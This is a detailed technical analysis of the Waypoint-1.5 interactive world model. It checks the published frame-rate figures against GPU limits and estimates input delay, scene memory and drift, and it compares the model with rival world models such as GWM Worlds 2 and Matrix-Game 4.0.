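2 × 1.28 billion weights × 512 tokens = 1.3 trillion operations.

At 66.28 latent frames per second, the RTX 5090 would have to perform 348 trillion BF16 operations per second if Overworld timed only the four denoising passes for each latent frame, or 435 trillion if it timed all five passes. *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025) lists the card's BF16 peak as 209.5 trillion. The RTX 4090, 5070 Ti and 3090 would also have to exceed their peaks.

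| Card | Needed if the table counts latent frames | NVIDIA's peak | Needed if it counts rendered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 348–435 | 209.5 | 87–109 |
| RTX 4090 | 350–437 | 165.2 | 87–109 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 210–262 | 87.9 | 52–66 |
| RTX 3090 | 113–142 | 71.2 | 28–35 |

All figures are for the 720p model in BF16, in trillions of operations per second. A card can run somewhat above the clock speed NVIDIA assumes, but not at twice that speed. NVIDIA also lists peaks twice as high for networks whose weights are zero in a regular pattern. Rajpal and colleagues describe no such pruning, and even the doubled peaks would be too low to explain the figures for the RTX 4090 and 5070 Ti.

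Memory speed sets a separate limit. The card has to read about 2.4 GB of BF16 weights on every pass, because they are far too large to keep on the chip itself. The 360p model ran at 277.52 latent frames per second on the RTX 5090. At four passes per frame, that would require reading about 2,660 GB per second, more than the 1,792 GB per second the card's memory can deliver. The RTX 3090 would need about 1,110 GB per second, and its memory can deliver 936.

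All 38 speeds in the paper's full table are exact multiples of 0.04. For example, 111.40 is 4 × 27.85, and 15.76 is 4 × 3.94. Only a quarter of numbers with two decimal places are multiples of 0.04, so the odds against all 38 being so by chance are about 10²³ to one. It looks as if someone measured latent frames per second to two decimal places, multiplied by four to get rendered frames, and kept the old label.

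Rajpal and colleagues set the threshold for smooth play at 30 latent frames per second, but this figure also makes more sense as rendered frames. Thirty latent frames per second would be 120 rendered frames per second, twice the rate the model was designed for, while 30 rendered frames per second is a common minimum for video games.

The table therefore almost certainly counts rendered frames, though this is an inference and one detail doesn't fit perfectly. The count of 1.3 trillion operations leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add about 0.8 trillion per pass once the stored history is full. With these included and five passes per frame, the RTX 4090 would have to exceed its peak by about 6 per cent and the 5070 Ti by about 20 per cent, even if the table counts rendered frames. Overworld may have timed only the four denoising passes, or run tests so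 short that the history was mostly empty. Neither explanation could make the latent-frame reading fit, because it needs four times as much computation.

The figures come from the draft in Overworld's code repository. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists the paper in its references with a preprint number from September 2026.

The correction, which treats the table's frames as rendered frames rather than latent ones, raises the RTX 5090's time per latent frame at 720p in INT8 from 9 milliseconds to 36, or about 7 milliseconds per pass. Decoding the four pictures takes about 5 milliseconds, which adds 14 per cent to the corrected time, instead of more than half to the original. At this speed, the pretrained model's 120 passes would take about 0.86 seconds per latent frame, 13 times too long for play at 60 frames per second.

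### Which cards reach 720p at 60 frames per second

In its release post on Hugging Face, Overworld says that "desktop hardware including RTX 3090 through 5090" can generate worlds at up to 720p and 60 frames per second. Whether the RTX 3090 reaches 60 depends on whether the paper's table counts latent or rendered frames. If it counts latent frames, the card would produce 149 rendered frames per second in INT8 and 86 in BF16; if it counts rendered frames, the figures are 37 and 22. Overworld's download page lists 30 frames per second for the card in INT8. The claim is hard to call false because it says "up to", but a buyer would reasonably expect a card named in that sentence to reach 60.

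Only three of the ten cards in the paper reach 60 rendered frames per second at 720p: the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card. The RTX 5070 Ti just misses it at 59.68. These results exclude decoding, which would lower them slightly unless the program decodes each frame while generating the next. The download page gives a lower figure for the RTX 5090, 56 frames per second without quantization, which is World Engine's default setting.

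The 360p model is much faster. In INT8 it exceeds 60 frames per second on all ten cards. In BF16 it exceeds 60 on eight of them, but reaches only 37 on the RTX 3060 and runs out of memory on the RTX 3070.

At a low frame rate, the action in Waypoint-1.5 presumably slows down, because the model has no input for elapsed time. It was trained on recordings in which each latent frame covers a fifteenth of a second, and it probably advances the scene by about that much whether the card takes 36 milliseconds or 107 to generate the frame. A conventional game engine measures the time since the last frame and moves everything further if the frame was slow, so a walk across a field takes ten seconds at both 30 and 60 frames per second.

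On a slow card, the world should therefore run in slow motion. A ten-second walk would take about 16 seconds on an RTX 3090 running at 37 frames per second, or 20 seconds at the 30 frames per second listed on the download page. On an RTX 3060 running the 720p model, it would take 38 seconds. Turning would slow down less, because the program can add up the mouse movement during the longer wait between frames and send a larger total. Overworld doesn't mention this effect, and a player could easily mistake it for a sluggish character.

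If a card is too fast, the display program has to limit it to 15 latent frames per second, or the world would run in fast forward. The 360p model can run at 347 frames per second on an RTX 5090, but because of this limit the player doesn't see a higher frame rate.

### The comparison with Waypoint-1

On the download page, Overworld compares the new model with Waypoint-1 on the RTX 5090. Both run without quantization and with four denoising steps.

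| | Waypoint-1 | Waypoint-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled resolution | 360p | 720p |
| Frames per second | 20 | 56 |
| Pictures per latent frame | 1 | 4 |
| Latent frames per second | 20 | 14 |

The first two rows are Overworld's. The other two follow from the change to World Engine by lapp0, which replaced the single picture that each call used to return with a group of four. (The 56 must also count rendered frames, since 56 latent frames per second would exceed the card's peak.)

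Waypoint-1.5 produces 2.8 times as many pictures per second as its predecessor, each with about four times as many pixels, going by the resolution labels. The network itself generates fewer latent frames per second than before, 14 instead of 20, but the frame rate is higher because each latent frame yields four pictures.

The change makes Waypoint-1.5 respond to the controls less often than Waypoint-1 on this card, though its video looks smoother. World Engine reads the controls once per latent frame, so the player's input can now affect the video 14 times a second, down from 20. With INT8, for which Overworld reported no Waypoint-1 results, the card could generate 18 latent frames a second, but the model's timing would limit input to 15 times a second.

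### How much INT8 helps

Rajpal and colleagues write that INT8 makes the model 1.5 to 2 times as fast as BF16 "across all GPUs". Their measurements support this for most cards but not all. The unit of speed doesn't affect this comparison, because it cancels out in the ratio.

| Card | INT8 gain at 720p | INT8 gain at 360p |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1.68 | 1.25 |
| RTX 4090 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 1.49 | 1.51 |
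| RTX 3090 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| RTX 3060 | 1.79 | 2.23 |

Nine of the ten cards ran both formats at both sizes, and 12 of the resulting 18 comparisons fall within the stated range. The RTX 4090 gains only 9 per cent at 720p, while the RTX 3060 exceeds that range at 360p. On the download page, the RTX 5090's gain at 720p is also smaller, at 29 per cent (from 56 to 72 frames per second).

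According to NVIDIA's figures, INT8 arithmetic has four times the peak speed of BF16 on each of the four cards in the earlier comparison. The model can't gain that much because the comparisons between tokens stay in BF16. At 720p, the weights account for about 1.3 trillion operations per pass and the comparisons for 0.8 trillion. If the first part ran four times as fast and the second no faster, the whole pass would speed up by a factor of

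(1.3 + 0.8) / (1.3/4 + 0.8) ≈ 1.9.

The RTX 5060 Ti and 3060 come close to this. The estimate is rough because it leaves out memory speed and the time needed to convert the tokens.

At 360p, the slower cards gain more from INT8, as expected, because the comparisons take a much smaller share of the work. The RTX 5090 gains only 25 per cent. It finishes each pass of the small model in 2 or 3 milliseconds, so the many short operations around the big multiplications probably take up much of the time. This could also explain why the RTX 5090 speeds up less than the RTX 3060 when moving from the 720p model to the 360p one. A full 360p pass takes between a fifth and a sixth of the operations of a 720p pass, and in INT8 the RTX 3060 runs it 5.2 times as fast, but the RTX 5090 only 3.1 times as fast.

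The RTX 4090's small INT8 gain at 720p may come from a wrong number in the BF16 column. That column lists the 4090 at 66.60 frames per second and the RTX 5090 at 66.28, although the 5090 has 27 per cent higher peak compute and 78 per cent more memory bandwidth. At 360p in BF16, the 4090 is 25 per cent slower than the 5090. If it were also 25 per cent slower at 720p, it would run at about 50 frames per second, and INT8 would make it nearly 1.5 times as fast. The RTX 3090 Ti result is also odd, because the card is 10 per cent slower than the 3090 at 360p in BF16 despite being the faster version. Rajpal and colleagues give one number for each test, with no repeat runs or margin of error, so small differences between cards may mean little.

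### Input delay

Frame rate is the number of pictures shown per second. Input delay is the time between a key press and the first picture that shows its effect. A game with a high frame rate can still feel slow to respond if its input delay is long.

On its GitHub page, Overworld advertises playable worlds with "60 FPS, sub-20ms latency". According to its abstract, the technical paper evaluates "latency and throughput", but the evaluation covers only throughput. Rajpal and colleagues treat latent frames per second as the measure of responsiveness. This is only partly right, because a key press also has to wait for the next latent frame to begin.

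Overworld's engine code lets us estimate the input delay. The program reads the controls once per latent frame, before the first denoising pass. At 60 frames per second, a new latent frame starts every 67 milliseconds, so a key press waits up to that long to be read, or 33 milliseconds on average. The card then has to finish all five passes, including the storage pass, before it decodes the pictures.

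The table gives the resulting delays in milliseconds for INT8, treating the paper's results as rendered frames. On cards that can't reach 60 frames per second, the next latent frame starts as soon as the last one finishes.

| Card and model | Generation time | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 360p | 12 | 12 | 45 | 78 |
| RTX 5090, 720p | 36 | 36 | 69 | 103 |
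| RTX 3060, 360p | 49 | 49 | 82 | 116 |
| RTX 4090, 720p | 55 | 55 | 88 | 122 |
| RTX 3090, 720p | 107 | 107 | 161 | 214 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 720p | 125 | 125 | 188 | 251 |

These are minimum estimates. Decoding adds about 5 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 and probably more on slower cards. The keyboard, display program and monitor add further delays. The first of the four new pictures shows only a sixtieth of a second of movement, so the player may not notice the response until the second or third.

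The training footage may also add delay. Games take some time to react to a key press, and Overworld's recordings match each press to the video from that moment. If a recorded game took 50 milliseconds to respond, the network would learn to respond 50 milliseconds late, in addition to the delays in the table.

With this design, the average latency can't fall below 20 milliseconds while the world runs at normal speed. Even if the card generated frames instantly, the wait for the next latent frame would average 33 milliseconds. If the figures in the paper's table count latent frames, the average for the RTX 5090 at 720p would still be 42 milliseconds. The slogan may refer to something else, such as the 17 milliseconds between pictures at 60 frames per second. It also describes the company's work in general and doesn't name Waypoint-1.5. Matiana was more careful when he told GamesBeat that "the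 goal" was a world with no latency.

A faster graphics card shortens the generation time but not the wait. To shorten the wait, Overworld would have to train a model whose latent frames each cover less time, for example two pictures instead of four. The network would then have to generate twice as many latent frames to maintain 60 pictures per second.

Overworld could measure the delay between a key press and the first movement on screen by filming the keyboard and screen together with a high-speed camera and counting the camera frames between the two. Testers of conventional games have long used this method, which includes every source of delay from the key to the monitor.

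### Tests from outside the company

No one seems to have published an independent speed test on an NVIDIA card. A reviewer on Product Hunt, a site for presenting new products, wrote that the frame rate and responsiveness were so high that Waypoint-1.5 felt like a proper first-person shooter. The reviewer didn't name a graphics card or give any measurements, so the comment can't be compared with Overworld's figures.

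The closest thing to an outside test is in *Fewer, Better Frames*, for which Katarzyński (2026) ran the Waypoint-1.5 family on an AMD Radeon RX 9070 XT under Windows. He used ONNX Runtime and DirectML, general-purpose software for running neural networks on different makers' cards. The model ran without official support from Overworld for AMD hardware, but it generated video more slowly than real time, and Katarzyński doesn't say by how much. He also used nine or ten denoising steps instead of four, and describes his setup as a fallback that doesn't show the model's best possible speed. An attempt with AMD's own software and an 8-bit format was unstable, so he left it out of his results.

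Katarzyński wanted to know how best to use a card that took more than a second to generate each second of video. One option is to generate about 30 simpler frames for each second of finished video. The other is to generate 15 frames with more denoising steps and a longer history, then use FSR4, AMD's software for inserting extra frames, to add one between each pair. He preferred the second option because the scenes stayed coherent longer.

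In live play, however, FSR4 would make the video look smoother but the controls respond later. It needs the frames on both sides before it can draw the one in between, so the program has to hold back each frame until the next one is ready.

Anyone with an RTX 3090 could check the unit in the paper's table by counting calls to World Engine per second once the program has finished compiling, since each call generates one latent frame. They wouldn't need the trained weights, because lapp0's change lets World Engine build a randomly initialized model for benchmarking, and the card does the same amount of work whatever values the weights have. For the 720p model in INT8, about nine calls per second would mean that the table counts rendered frames, while about 37 would mean that the label is right.

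## How long a generated world holds together

A generated world can change while the player looks elsewhere, even at a high frame rate. Waypoint-1.5 stores about eight and a half seconds of history, and once a place drops out of that history, the network has to generate it again from scratch. Scenery that stays on screen can also change through drift, because each frame builds on the errors in earlier ones.

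### Ten seconds away from a door

Suppose a player looks at a red door for ten seconds, turns to the opposite wall for another ten, and then turns back. At 60 frames per second, latent frame 150 is the first without the door, and the player turns back at latent frame 300. The table, worked out from Overworld's cache code, shows how many stored frames of the door the transformer's blocks can use while the player is facing away.

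| Time since the door left the screen | Door frames in each of the 18 short-range blocks | Door frames in each of the 6 long-range blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds | 9 | 15 |
| 1 second | 0 | 14 |
| 2 seconds | 0 | 12 |
| 5 seconds | 0 | 6 |
| 8 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 0 | 0 |

The short-range blocks lose the door after one second. The long-range blocks keep a shrinking sample of the views of it. Frame 272 overwrites the last of these views 8.1 seconds after the door left the screen, and the program keeps no copy.

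When the player turns back, the network has only frames of the opposite wall, the mouse movement and what it learned from game footage. It may well generate a door, because stone corridors in games often have them, but no stored frame shows that the original door was red or where it stood. The frames of the wall could contain indirect traces of the door, but they seem more likely to preserve the corridor's general style than the door's colour.

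The stores hold a fixed number of frames, so they cover more real time on a slower card. An RTX 3090 running the 720p model at 37 rendered frames per second generates only about 93 latent frames in ten seconds. The long-range blocks would still have about four views of the door when the player turned back.

Ten seconds is a short time to be away from a place in a game, and the founders envision much longer absences. Matiana told GamesBeat about an internal experiment in which someone films a walk around their house, and the video becomes the starting context for a game set there. The network can use only the last eight and a half seconds of footage, and after the same amount of play, it can no longer use any of the video. A player who leaves the kitchen for half a minute may come back to a different kitchen. Matiana also described a favourite example of Castricato's, in which a viewer steps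 into a film and has a beer with the protagonist, who "remembers your conversation", but Waypoint-1.5 has no way to store a conversation.

A developer could try to work around the limit by using Overworld's engine code to insert a saved picture of the door into the history. The developer's own program would have to track the player's position to know when to insert the picture.

Standing still in front of the door keeps it in the history but doesn't prevent drift. The door may have turned slightly orange by the time the seed frame drops out, and the history then contains no record of the original red. Small errors add up quickly if they all go the same way. If each latent frame were 0.1 per cent brighter than the last, the picture would be almost 2.5 times as bright after a minute. Overworld hasn't published how much drift remains in the final model.

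### Overworld's warnings and missing measurements

Overworld warns on the 720p model's download page that long rollouts "may drift, collapse, or become inconsistent". It also warns of "unstable geometry, object persistence failures, or implausible motion".

With unstable geometry, a straight wall might bend as the player walks past. If object persistence fails, a barrel that goes out of sight behind a pillar might never reappear. Both can happen well within the eight and a half seconds, because the network may not use what a stored frame shows. Collapse is worse than drift because the picture stops being a recognizable place. Recovery is then unlikely without a reset or a new picture, because the history soon contains only broken frames.

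Overworld doesn't say how soon or how often any of this happens. It says on the same page that more training data improved coherence "over longer interactions", again without a measurement.

The technical paper doesn't measure how long a generated world stays consistent. Rajpal and colleagues show five sample rollouts, each as a row of five pictures, and write in the caption that the model "maintains visual coherence and scene consistency over long horizons". The caption doesn't give the time between pictures or explain how the team chose the samples. The introduction names two common measures for video generators, Video-Bench and FVD, but the paper reports neither for its own model. The team evaluated only speed, not picture quality, whether the view follows the controls, or whether a place looks the same on a second visit.

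Good-looking samples are weak evidence of a stable world. *WanderBench* (2026) tested models that show the events of a recorded video from new camera positions. One of them, WorldForge v2, scored 85.8 out of 100 for visual quality on clips of 3 to 8 seconds and 74.0 on clips of 15 to 25 seconds. Its score for the consistency of revisited places fell much further, from 50.0 to 20.5. The longer clips were also harder in other ways.

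### Katarzyński's experiment

Katarzyński's experiment on an AMD RX 9070 XT seems to be the only published one on the coherence of Waypoint-1.5's worlds. He worked offline, with scripted controls instead of a live player, and compared two ways of making a 30-frame-per-second video. The frame rates in the table refer to the finished video, because his card generated both versions slower than real time.

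| | Long-context version | Short-context version |
|---|---|---|
| Context setting | 384 | 128 for the forest, 112 for the other scenes |
| Denoising steps | 10 | 9 |
| Generated frames per second of video | 15 | About 30 |
| Interpolated frames per second of video | 15 | None |

Katarzyński doesn't define the unit of the context setting. If the unit is frames, as in the 512-frame window that Overworld advertises, the long-context version had three quarters of the full window and the short-context version had about a quarter. The long-context version generated half as many frames, so he could spend about twice as much computing time on each one.

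AMD's FSR4 then added a frame between each pair. FSR4 normally gets the movement and depth of everything on screen from a game engine, but Waypoint supplies neither. Katarzyński estimated the movement from the difference between successive latent frames and used one latent channel in place of depth. He multiplied the movement by 8, which he gives as the autoencoder's compression factor. The released model's autoencoder has a compression factor of 16, so either his estimates were half the correct size or the model he exported differed from the released one.

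He made 15-second videos of four scenes, with the same starting picture and controls for both versions:

- **Forest:** a path runs between dark trunks in fog. By the middle of the short-context video, the colours had become warmer, the trunks had blurred into unstable vertical shapes and the path was breaking up. The long-context version still looked like a wooded path near the end.
- **Sword:** the player holds a sword in front of a hillside. The short-context version kept something like a sword for longer than it kept the landscape.
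- **Desert:** the long-context version preserved the road, the cacti and the distant flat-topped hills for longer.
- **Snow:** both versions struggled with the bright, plain surfaces, but the short-context one developed blocky, reflective patches sooner.

Katarzyński judged the videos himself and didn't report when either version failed, because he considered any threshold too subjective. He added two automatic measures that compare each frame with the next. LPIPS uses a trained image network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, so lower means more alike. SSIM compares the pictures' structure, and higher means more alike. He calculated both for all the frames and again at 15 frames per second, which leaves out the interpolated ones. Each table cell lists the long-context result first, then the short-context one.

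| Scene | LPIPS, all frames | LPIPS, 15 per second | SSIM, all frames | SSIM, 15 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.0449 / 0.0677 | 0.0747 / 0.0931 | 0.7123 / 0.6118 | 0.5047 / 0.5404 |
| Sword | 0.0404 / 0.0568 | 0.0664 / 0.0753 | 0.7192 / 0.6014 | 0.5729 / 0.5779 |
| Desert | 0.0365 / 0.0562 | 0.0590 / 0.0765 | 0.7815 / 0.6833 | 0.6529 / 0.6386 |
| Snow | 0.0480 / 0.0660 | 0.0763 / 0.0959 | 0.7856 / 0.7283 | 0.6364 / 0.6324 |

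The long-context version has better LPIPS in every comparison. Its SSIM is also better when interpolated frames are included, but worse in the forest and sword scenes when they are excluded.

Katarzyński also measured how long the middle of the picture took to start moving steadily sideways after a scripted turn command. The long-context version turned sooner in three scenes: after 0.47 seconds compared with 1.77 in the forest, 0.53 compared with 2.10 in the desert, and 0.13 compared with 1.57 in the snow. In the sword scene it turned later, after 3.77 seconds compared with 2.30. He suggests that the sword, which stays still on the screen, interfered with the detection.

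These figures don't measure input delay. In the released setup, the controls affect the next latent frame, a fifteenth of a second later, so a two-second wait is hard to explain as a normal response. Either the detector registered a turn only after a lot of movement, or the controls had little effect at first in some of the videos.

### How much of the result holds up

Part of the LPIPS advantage comes from the interpolation. An interpolated frame blends its two neighbours, so it resembles both. The long-context version's LPIPS is 27 to 35 per cent lower than the other version's when all frames are included, and 12 to 23 per cent lower when the interpolated frames are left out.

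Katarzyński attributes the mixed SSIM results to the longer gap between frames at 15 per second, which gives the scene more time to change. That explains why SSIM drops for both versions when he leaves frames out, but not why the long-context version does worse in two scenes, because he spaced the frames equally in both.

The remaining LPIPS difference may have little to do with memory, because comparing neighbouring frames measures how much the picture changes from one moment to the next. A frozen picture would get a perfect score, and a video that gradually turned a forest into a desert could also score well.

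The frame rate is a further difficulty, because Katarzyński describes decoding one picture from each latent frame, whereas the released model decodes four. If the short-context version really used 30 latent frames per second of video, it ran at twice the rate the model was trained for and fitted about 30 seconds of events into 15 seconds of video. Its neighbouring frames would differ more just because more happened between them. It would also have made twice as many successive predictions in each video, giving errors more chances to build up regardless of context length.

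Context, frame rate and step count all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The extra step probably mattered least, since ten steps is close to nine. To separate the effects, Katarzyński could run all eight combinations of the two contexts, two frame rates and two step counts on each scene. He could also choose the scenes at random instead of by hand, and have people rate the videos without knowing the settings.

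Higher settings may not always be better. When he tried the sword scene with a context setting of 512 and 12 steps, the result was visibly worse than with 384 and 10, though still better than the short-context version. He thinks the still sword and the moving background may place conflicting demands on the network. The number of steps may also be a cause, because Overworld trained the released model to generate each frame in four.

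Even with these objections, the videos differ visibly. In four scenes, Waypoint's worlds deteriorated sooner with less context and more generated frames, and the damage was obvious within 15 seconds. How fast a world deteriorates therefore depends heavily on the settings. But Katarzyński didn't test the released four-step, real-time setup, so his times reveal little about how long a world lasts for someone playing in Biome.

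### What players have reported

Reports from players are scarce. In April 2026, a commenter on Product Hunt, apparently the person who had posted the launch there, praised the fluid shooting but said that switching weapons sometimes looked wrong and that a few enemies were unintentionally funny. The commenter didn't say how long they had played.

The clearest complaints about memory concern the first Waypoint, which had a two-second context. In avaer's Hacker News thread from January 2026, roskelld, whose fantasy scene had turned into science fiction, reported "no spatial memory, no collision". avaer replied that this matched their own experience that day. The newer model's longer context should help when the player looks away briefly, but no one seems to have published a timed account of leaving a place in Waypoint-1.5 and coming back.

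### Tests of revisited places

Publishing an FVD score wouldn't show how long Waypoint-1.5's worlds hold together. FVD compares the overall statistics of generated videos with those of real ones. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) points out that it can't measure whether a model retains the specific scene it generated moments ago. For example, a model could score well even if it replaced every door with an equally realistic one.

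A better test is to leave a place, return and compare the two views, which can reveal differences that a check for smooth, stable video would miss. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, not including Waypoint, in sessions with target lengths of one to three minutes. Two of them, Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0, kept the main subject's appearance about equally stable, scoring 79.39 and 79.43 out of 100. On revisited places, Lyra 2.0 scored 79.81 and Matrix-Game 2.0 scored 24.78.

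Revisit scores can also mislead, because a model that barely moves the camera will show the same view at the end. In the same benchmark, Cosmos 3 scored 79.27 on revisits, almost as high as Lyra 2.0, but turned the camera correctly for only 24 per cent of turn commands. Some of its score may come from views that hardly changed.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, correct for this by taking three kinds of frame pairs from the same video. They measure the similarity s between the first view and the return, between frames equally far apart in time that don't show a return, and between frames only moments apart. From these they calculate

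(s_return − s_ordinary) / (s_short − s_ordinary).

If the three similarities for the red door were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90, the score would be 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. A nearly frozen video might have similarities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96, which give a score of zero. Six people rated the consistency of 210 videos, and their ratings correlated fairly well with the score, at 0.547. Plain similarity matched the ratings slightly better, at 0.594, but it gave higher scores to videos with less movement.

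Gu and colleagues tested seven models, again without Waypoint. The two that simply reuse earlier frames as context scored 0.10 and 0.14, while the best model, which looks up relevant older frames, scored 0.71. Waypoint-1.5 also relies on recent frames, so it may well score low too, but the models differ in too many ways to predict this firmly.

Their test would need longer videos for Waypoint-1.5, because the roughly 481 frames they use last only eight seconds at 60 frames per second and fit inside the model's history. Retracing the route is also a problem, since turning the mouse left and then right by the same amount may not restore the original view. *WorldRoamBench* (2026) allows for such errors by comparing scene geometry instead of matching frames directly.

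A tester could use World Engine's save function to save a Waypoint-1.5 session after ten seconds in front of a door, then resume from that point six times, keeping the door out of view for 0.5, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 seconds. If the stored frames keep the door the same, scores for how closely it matches its earlier appearance should drop after about one second out of view and again after about eight. With two seconds to look at the door after each return, testing 100 starting pictures would take less than five hours at normal speed, even if the tester replayed the opening ten seconds every time.

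Software that reconstructs the camera's path from the video could check the controls at the same time, as Wang and colleagues do. A tester could measure drift separately by running more sessions with no input for three minutes and comparing the colours and shapes on screen with the seed frame.

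## How it compares with cloud systems and other open models

Waypoint-1.5's rivals in late 2026 differ from it in capabilities and design as well as frame rate. Runway's cloud system adds sound and typed commands, several open models can look up places the player left long ago, and the newest Matrix-Game has a conventional game engine underlying its images.

### The systems in late 2026

The video company Runway announced GWM Worlds 2 on 3 September 2026 as a research preview. According to Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), the system generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second, in sessions of no preset length. Players move the camera and type what should happen, such as a sword slash or a room flooding with water, and can assign actions they use often to keys.

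Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, also runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, as Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Matrix-Game 4.0*. Researchers were still comparing their models with Genie 3 in October 2026.

Among open models, the Matrix-Game series has changed fastest. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a memory for places. Two months later, Zhang and colleagues added a game engine in version 4.0. Tencent's HY-World 1.5 includes HY-WorldPlay, an 8-billion-parameter video model. In Qian and colleagues' test, it produced 1.1 one-minute videos per hour on eight H100s. Tencent advertises real-time generation, so the test presumably used the slow version from before distillation.

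The model from lucidml is much smaller, with 516 million parameters. Its developer, abhisheksensharma, shows recorded play sessions in *A Deep Neural Network that turns Any Image into a Playable Game!* (2026) but gives no resolution or frame rate.

| System | Date | Picture | Hardware | Controls | Memory of places | Sound | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint-1.5 | April 2026 | 1024 × 512, 60 fps | One RTX 4090 or 5090 | Keyboard, mouse | Last 8.5 seconds | No | Open |
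| GWM Worlds 2 | September 2026 | 720p, 24 fps | Cloud | Typed actions, camera | Written scene description | Yes | Closed |
| Genie 3 | 2025 | 720p, 24 fps | Cloud | Movement and view | Method unpublished | None announced | Closed |
| HY-WorldPlay | 2025 | 480p in the test above | Eight H100s in that test | Keyboard, mouse | Looks up old frames | None announced | Open |
| lucidml 516M | June 2026 | Not stated | One RTX 5090 | Keyboard | Not stated | None announced | None announced |
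| Matrix-Game 3.5 | August 2026 | 1280 × 704, up to 20 fps | One H100 | Camera, text | Patch memory | None announced | Open |
| Matrix-Game 4.0 | October 2026 | 864 × 480, 60 fps | One RTX 5090 | Game controls, text requests | Game engine | Simple effects from game code | Open |

Frame rates alone don't rank these systems, as the Matrix-Game series shows. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026) advertised up to 40 frames per second at 720p, twice the rate of version 3.5. But in one-minute videos along simple routes, version 3.5's camera was off by 1.63 degrees on average, compared with 12.96 degrees for version 3.0. (Qian and colleagues measured this before distilling version 3.5 into its fast form.)

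How often a model can respond to input also depends on how many pictures it generates at once. Matrix-Game 3.5 makes three latent frames, or 12 pictures, at a time. At 20 frames per second, new input can therefore change the video fewer than twice a second, compared with 15 times for Waypoint-1.5. Matrix-Game 4.0 makes four pictures at a time, as Waypoint-1.5 does. Zhang and colleagues measured 112 milliseconds from a key press to the first frame that reflects it. The estimated average for the 720p Waypoint-1.5 model on the same card is 69 milliseconds, but that excludes decoding and delays in the display program, so the real difference may be small.

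### A large pretrained model or a small one from scratch

Overworld trained Waypoint-1.5 from random weights. Many rival models start from a video generator that has already learned from ordinary footage how water, streets and faces look. Matrix-Game 3.5 and 4.0 start from the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, and Runway started from its own audio and video model.

Starting from a pretrained generator means training needs much less game footage. Zhang and colleagues used 1,712 hours from four games, less than 2 per cent of Overworld's 100,000 hours. Each of their recordings has two synchronized versions, one with full graphics and one with plain coloured blocks, so the network can learn to turn the blocks into detailed scenery. A pretrained generator also keeps its ability to follow text. Qian and colleagues used written prompts to make a volcano, a dog, a train and a UFO appear during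 their videos.

Developers then have to convert the generator for live use, because Wan, for example, processes a whole clip at once. Zhang and colleagues converted it in four stages:

1. They trained the network for 4,000 steps to turn the plain video into the detailed version, still processing whole clips.
2. They trained it for 20,000 steps to generate each latent frame from earlier real frames only.
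3. In another 5,000 steps, it learned to reach a clean frame in a few large denoising steps.
4. In the last 1,000 steps, it learned from its own rollouts through DMD, the distillation method that Overworld also uses.

Each training step used 64 clips of 81 frames. By a rough count, training took about 10²¹ operations per game, a few per cent of the 3.5 × 10²² estimated for one pass of Waypoint-1.5 through its training footage. That count excludes the operations used to train Wan itself, and Zhang and colleagues need a separate model for each game.

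A larger model normally takes more computation per frame. The table's estimates count two operations per parameter for each token, and exclude comparisons between tokens and any extra tokens for memory.

| | Waypoint-1.5 | Matrix-Game 4.0 | Matrix-Game 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.28 billion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Tokens per latent frame | 512 | 405 | 880 |
| Passes per latent frame | 5 | 2 | At least 3 |
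| Operations per latent frame | 6.6 trillion | 8.1 trillion | At least 26 trillion |

Matrix-Game 4.0 has nearly four times as many parameters as Waypoint-1.5 but needs only about a quarter more computation, because it can generate a frame in one denoising step instead of four. On an RTX 5090, Matrix-Game 4.0 runs at 83 frames per second and Waypoint-1.5 in INT8 runs at 111, which is consistent with the difference in computation. One step is probably enough for Matrix-Game 4.0 because the engine has already determined the layout of the scene, while Waypoint-1.5 has to generate the layout as well as the detail.

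Developers no longer need a small network to run a world model on home computers. With fixed text prompts, Matrix-Game 4.0 runs at about 58 frames per second on the 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti.

A pretrained model's autoencoder can slow down a world model built on it. *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026) describes a local model derived from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, which is almost exactly Waypoint-1.5's size. On an RTX 4090, it reaches 14 to 15 frames per second at 480p, while Waypoint-1.5 reaches about 73 with a slightly larger picture. Wan 2.1's autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture 8-fold instead of 16-fold. At 832 by 480 pixels, this leaves about 1,560 tokens per latent frame, three times as many as Waypoint-1.5 has.

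The lucidml model is built on lucidml's own image generator, which has 420 million parameters. The developer added layers that connect successive frames and trained the result on video and gameplay. This avoids both a large inherited network and the need to learn what pictures look like from game footage alone.

These comparisons don't show whether training from scratch or starting from a video generator gives better worlds for the same money. Testing that would require training two networks of equal size on the same game footage, one with each approach.

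### Ways to remember a place

Waypoint-1.5 uses a short history of frames, which takes the same computing resources to process whether the session has lasted a minute or an hour. Other developers store older frames as well as recent ones, and retrieve those that show places the player is about to see again.

Matrix-Game 3.5 does this with patch memory. Suppose the player turns away from a red door and comes back a minute later. For each patch of the old frames, the program has stored the camera's position and an estimate of the distance to what the patch shows. It uses these to calculate the patch's position in space and where it should appear in the new view. If two patches land in the same place, the program keeps the nearer one, so a pillar hides the wall behind it. The patches that show the door enter the network as extra tokens, and the network fills in whatever the memory doesn't cover.

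In such a memory, the program would store a moving object in several places, leaving ghost copies. A filter therefore removes people, vehicles and animals that have moved. Four reference pictures help keep the player's character looking the same.

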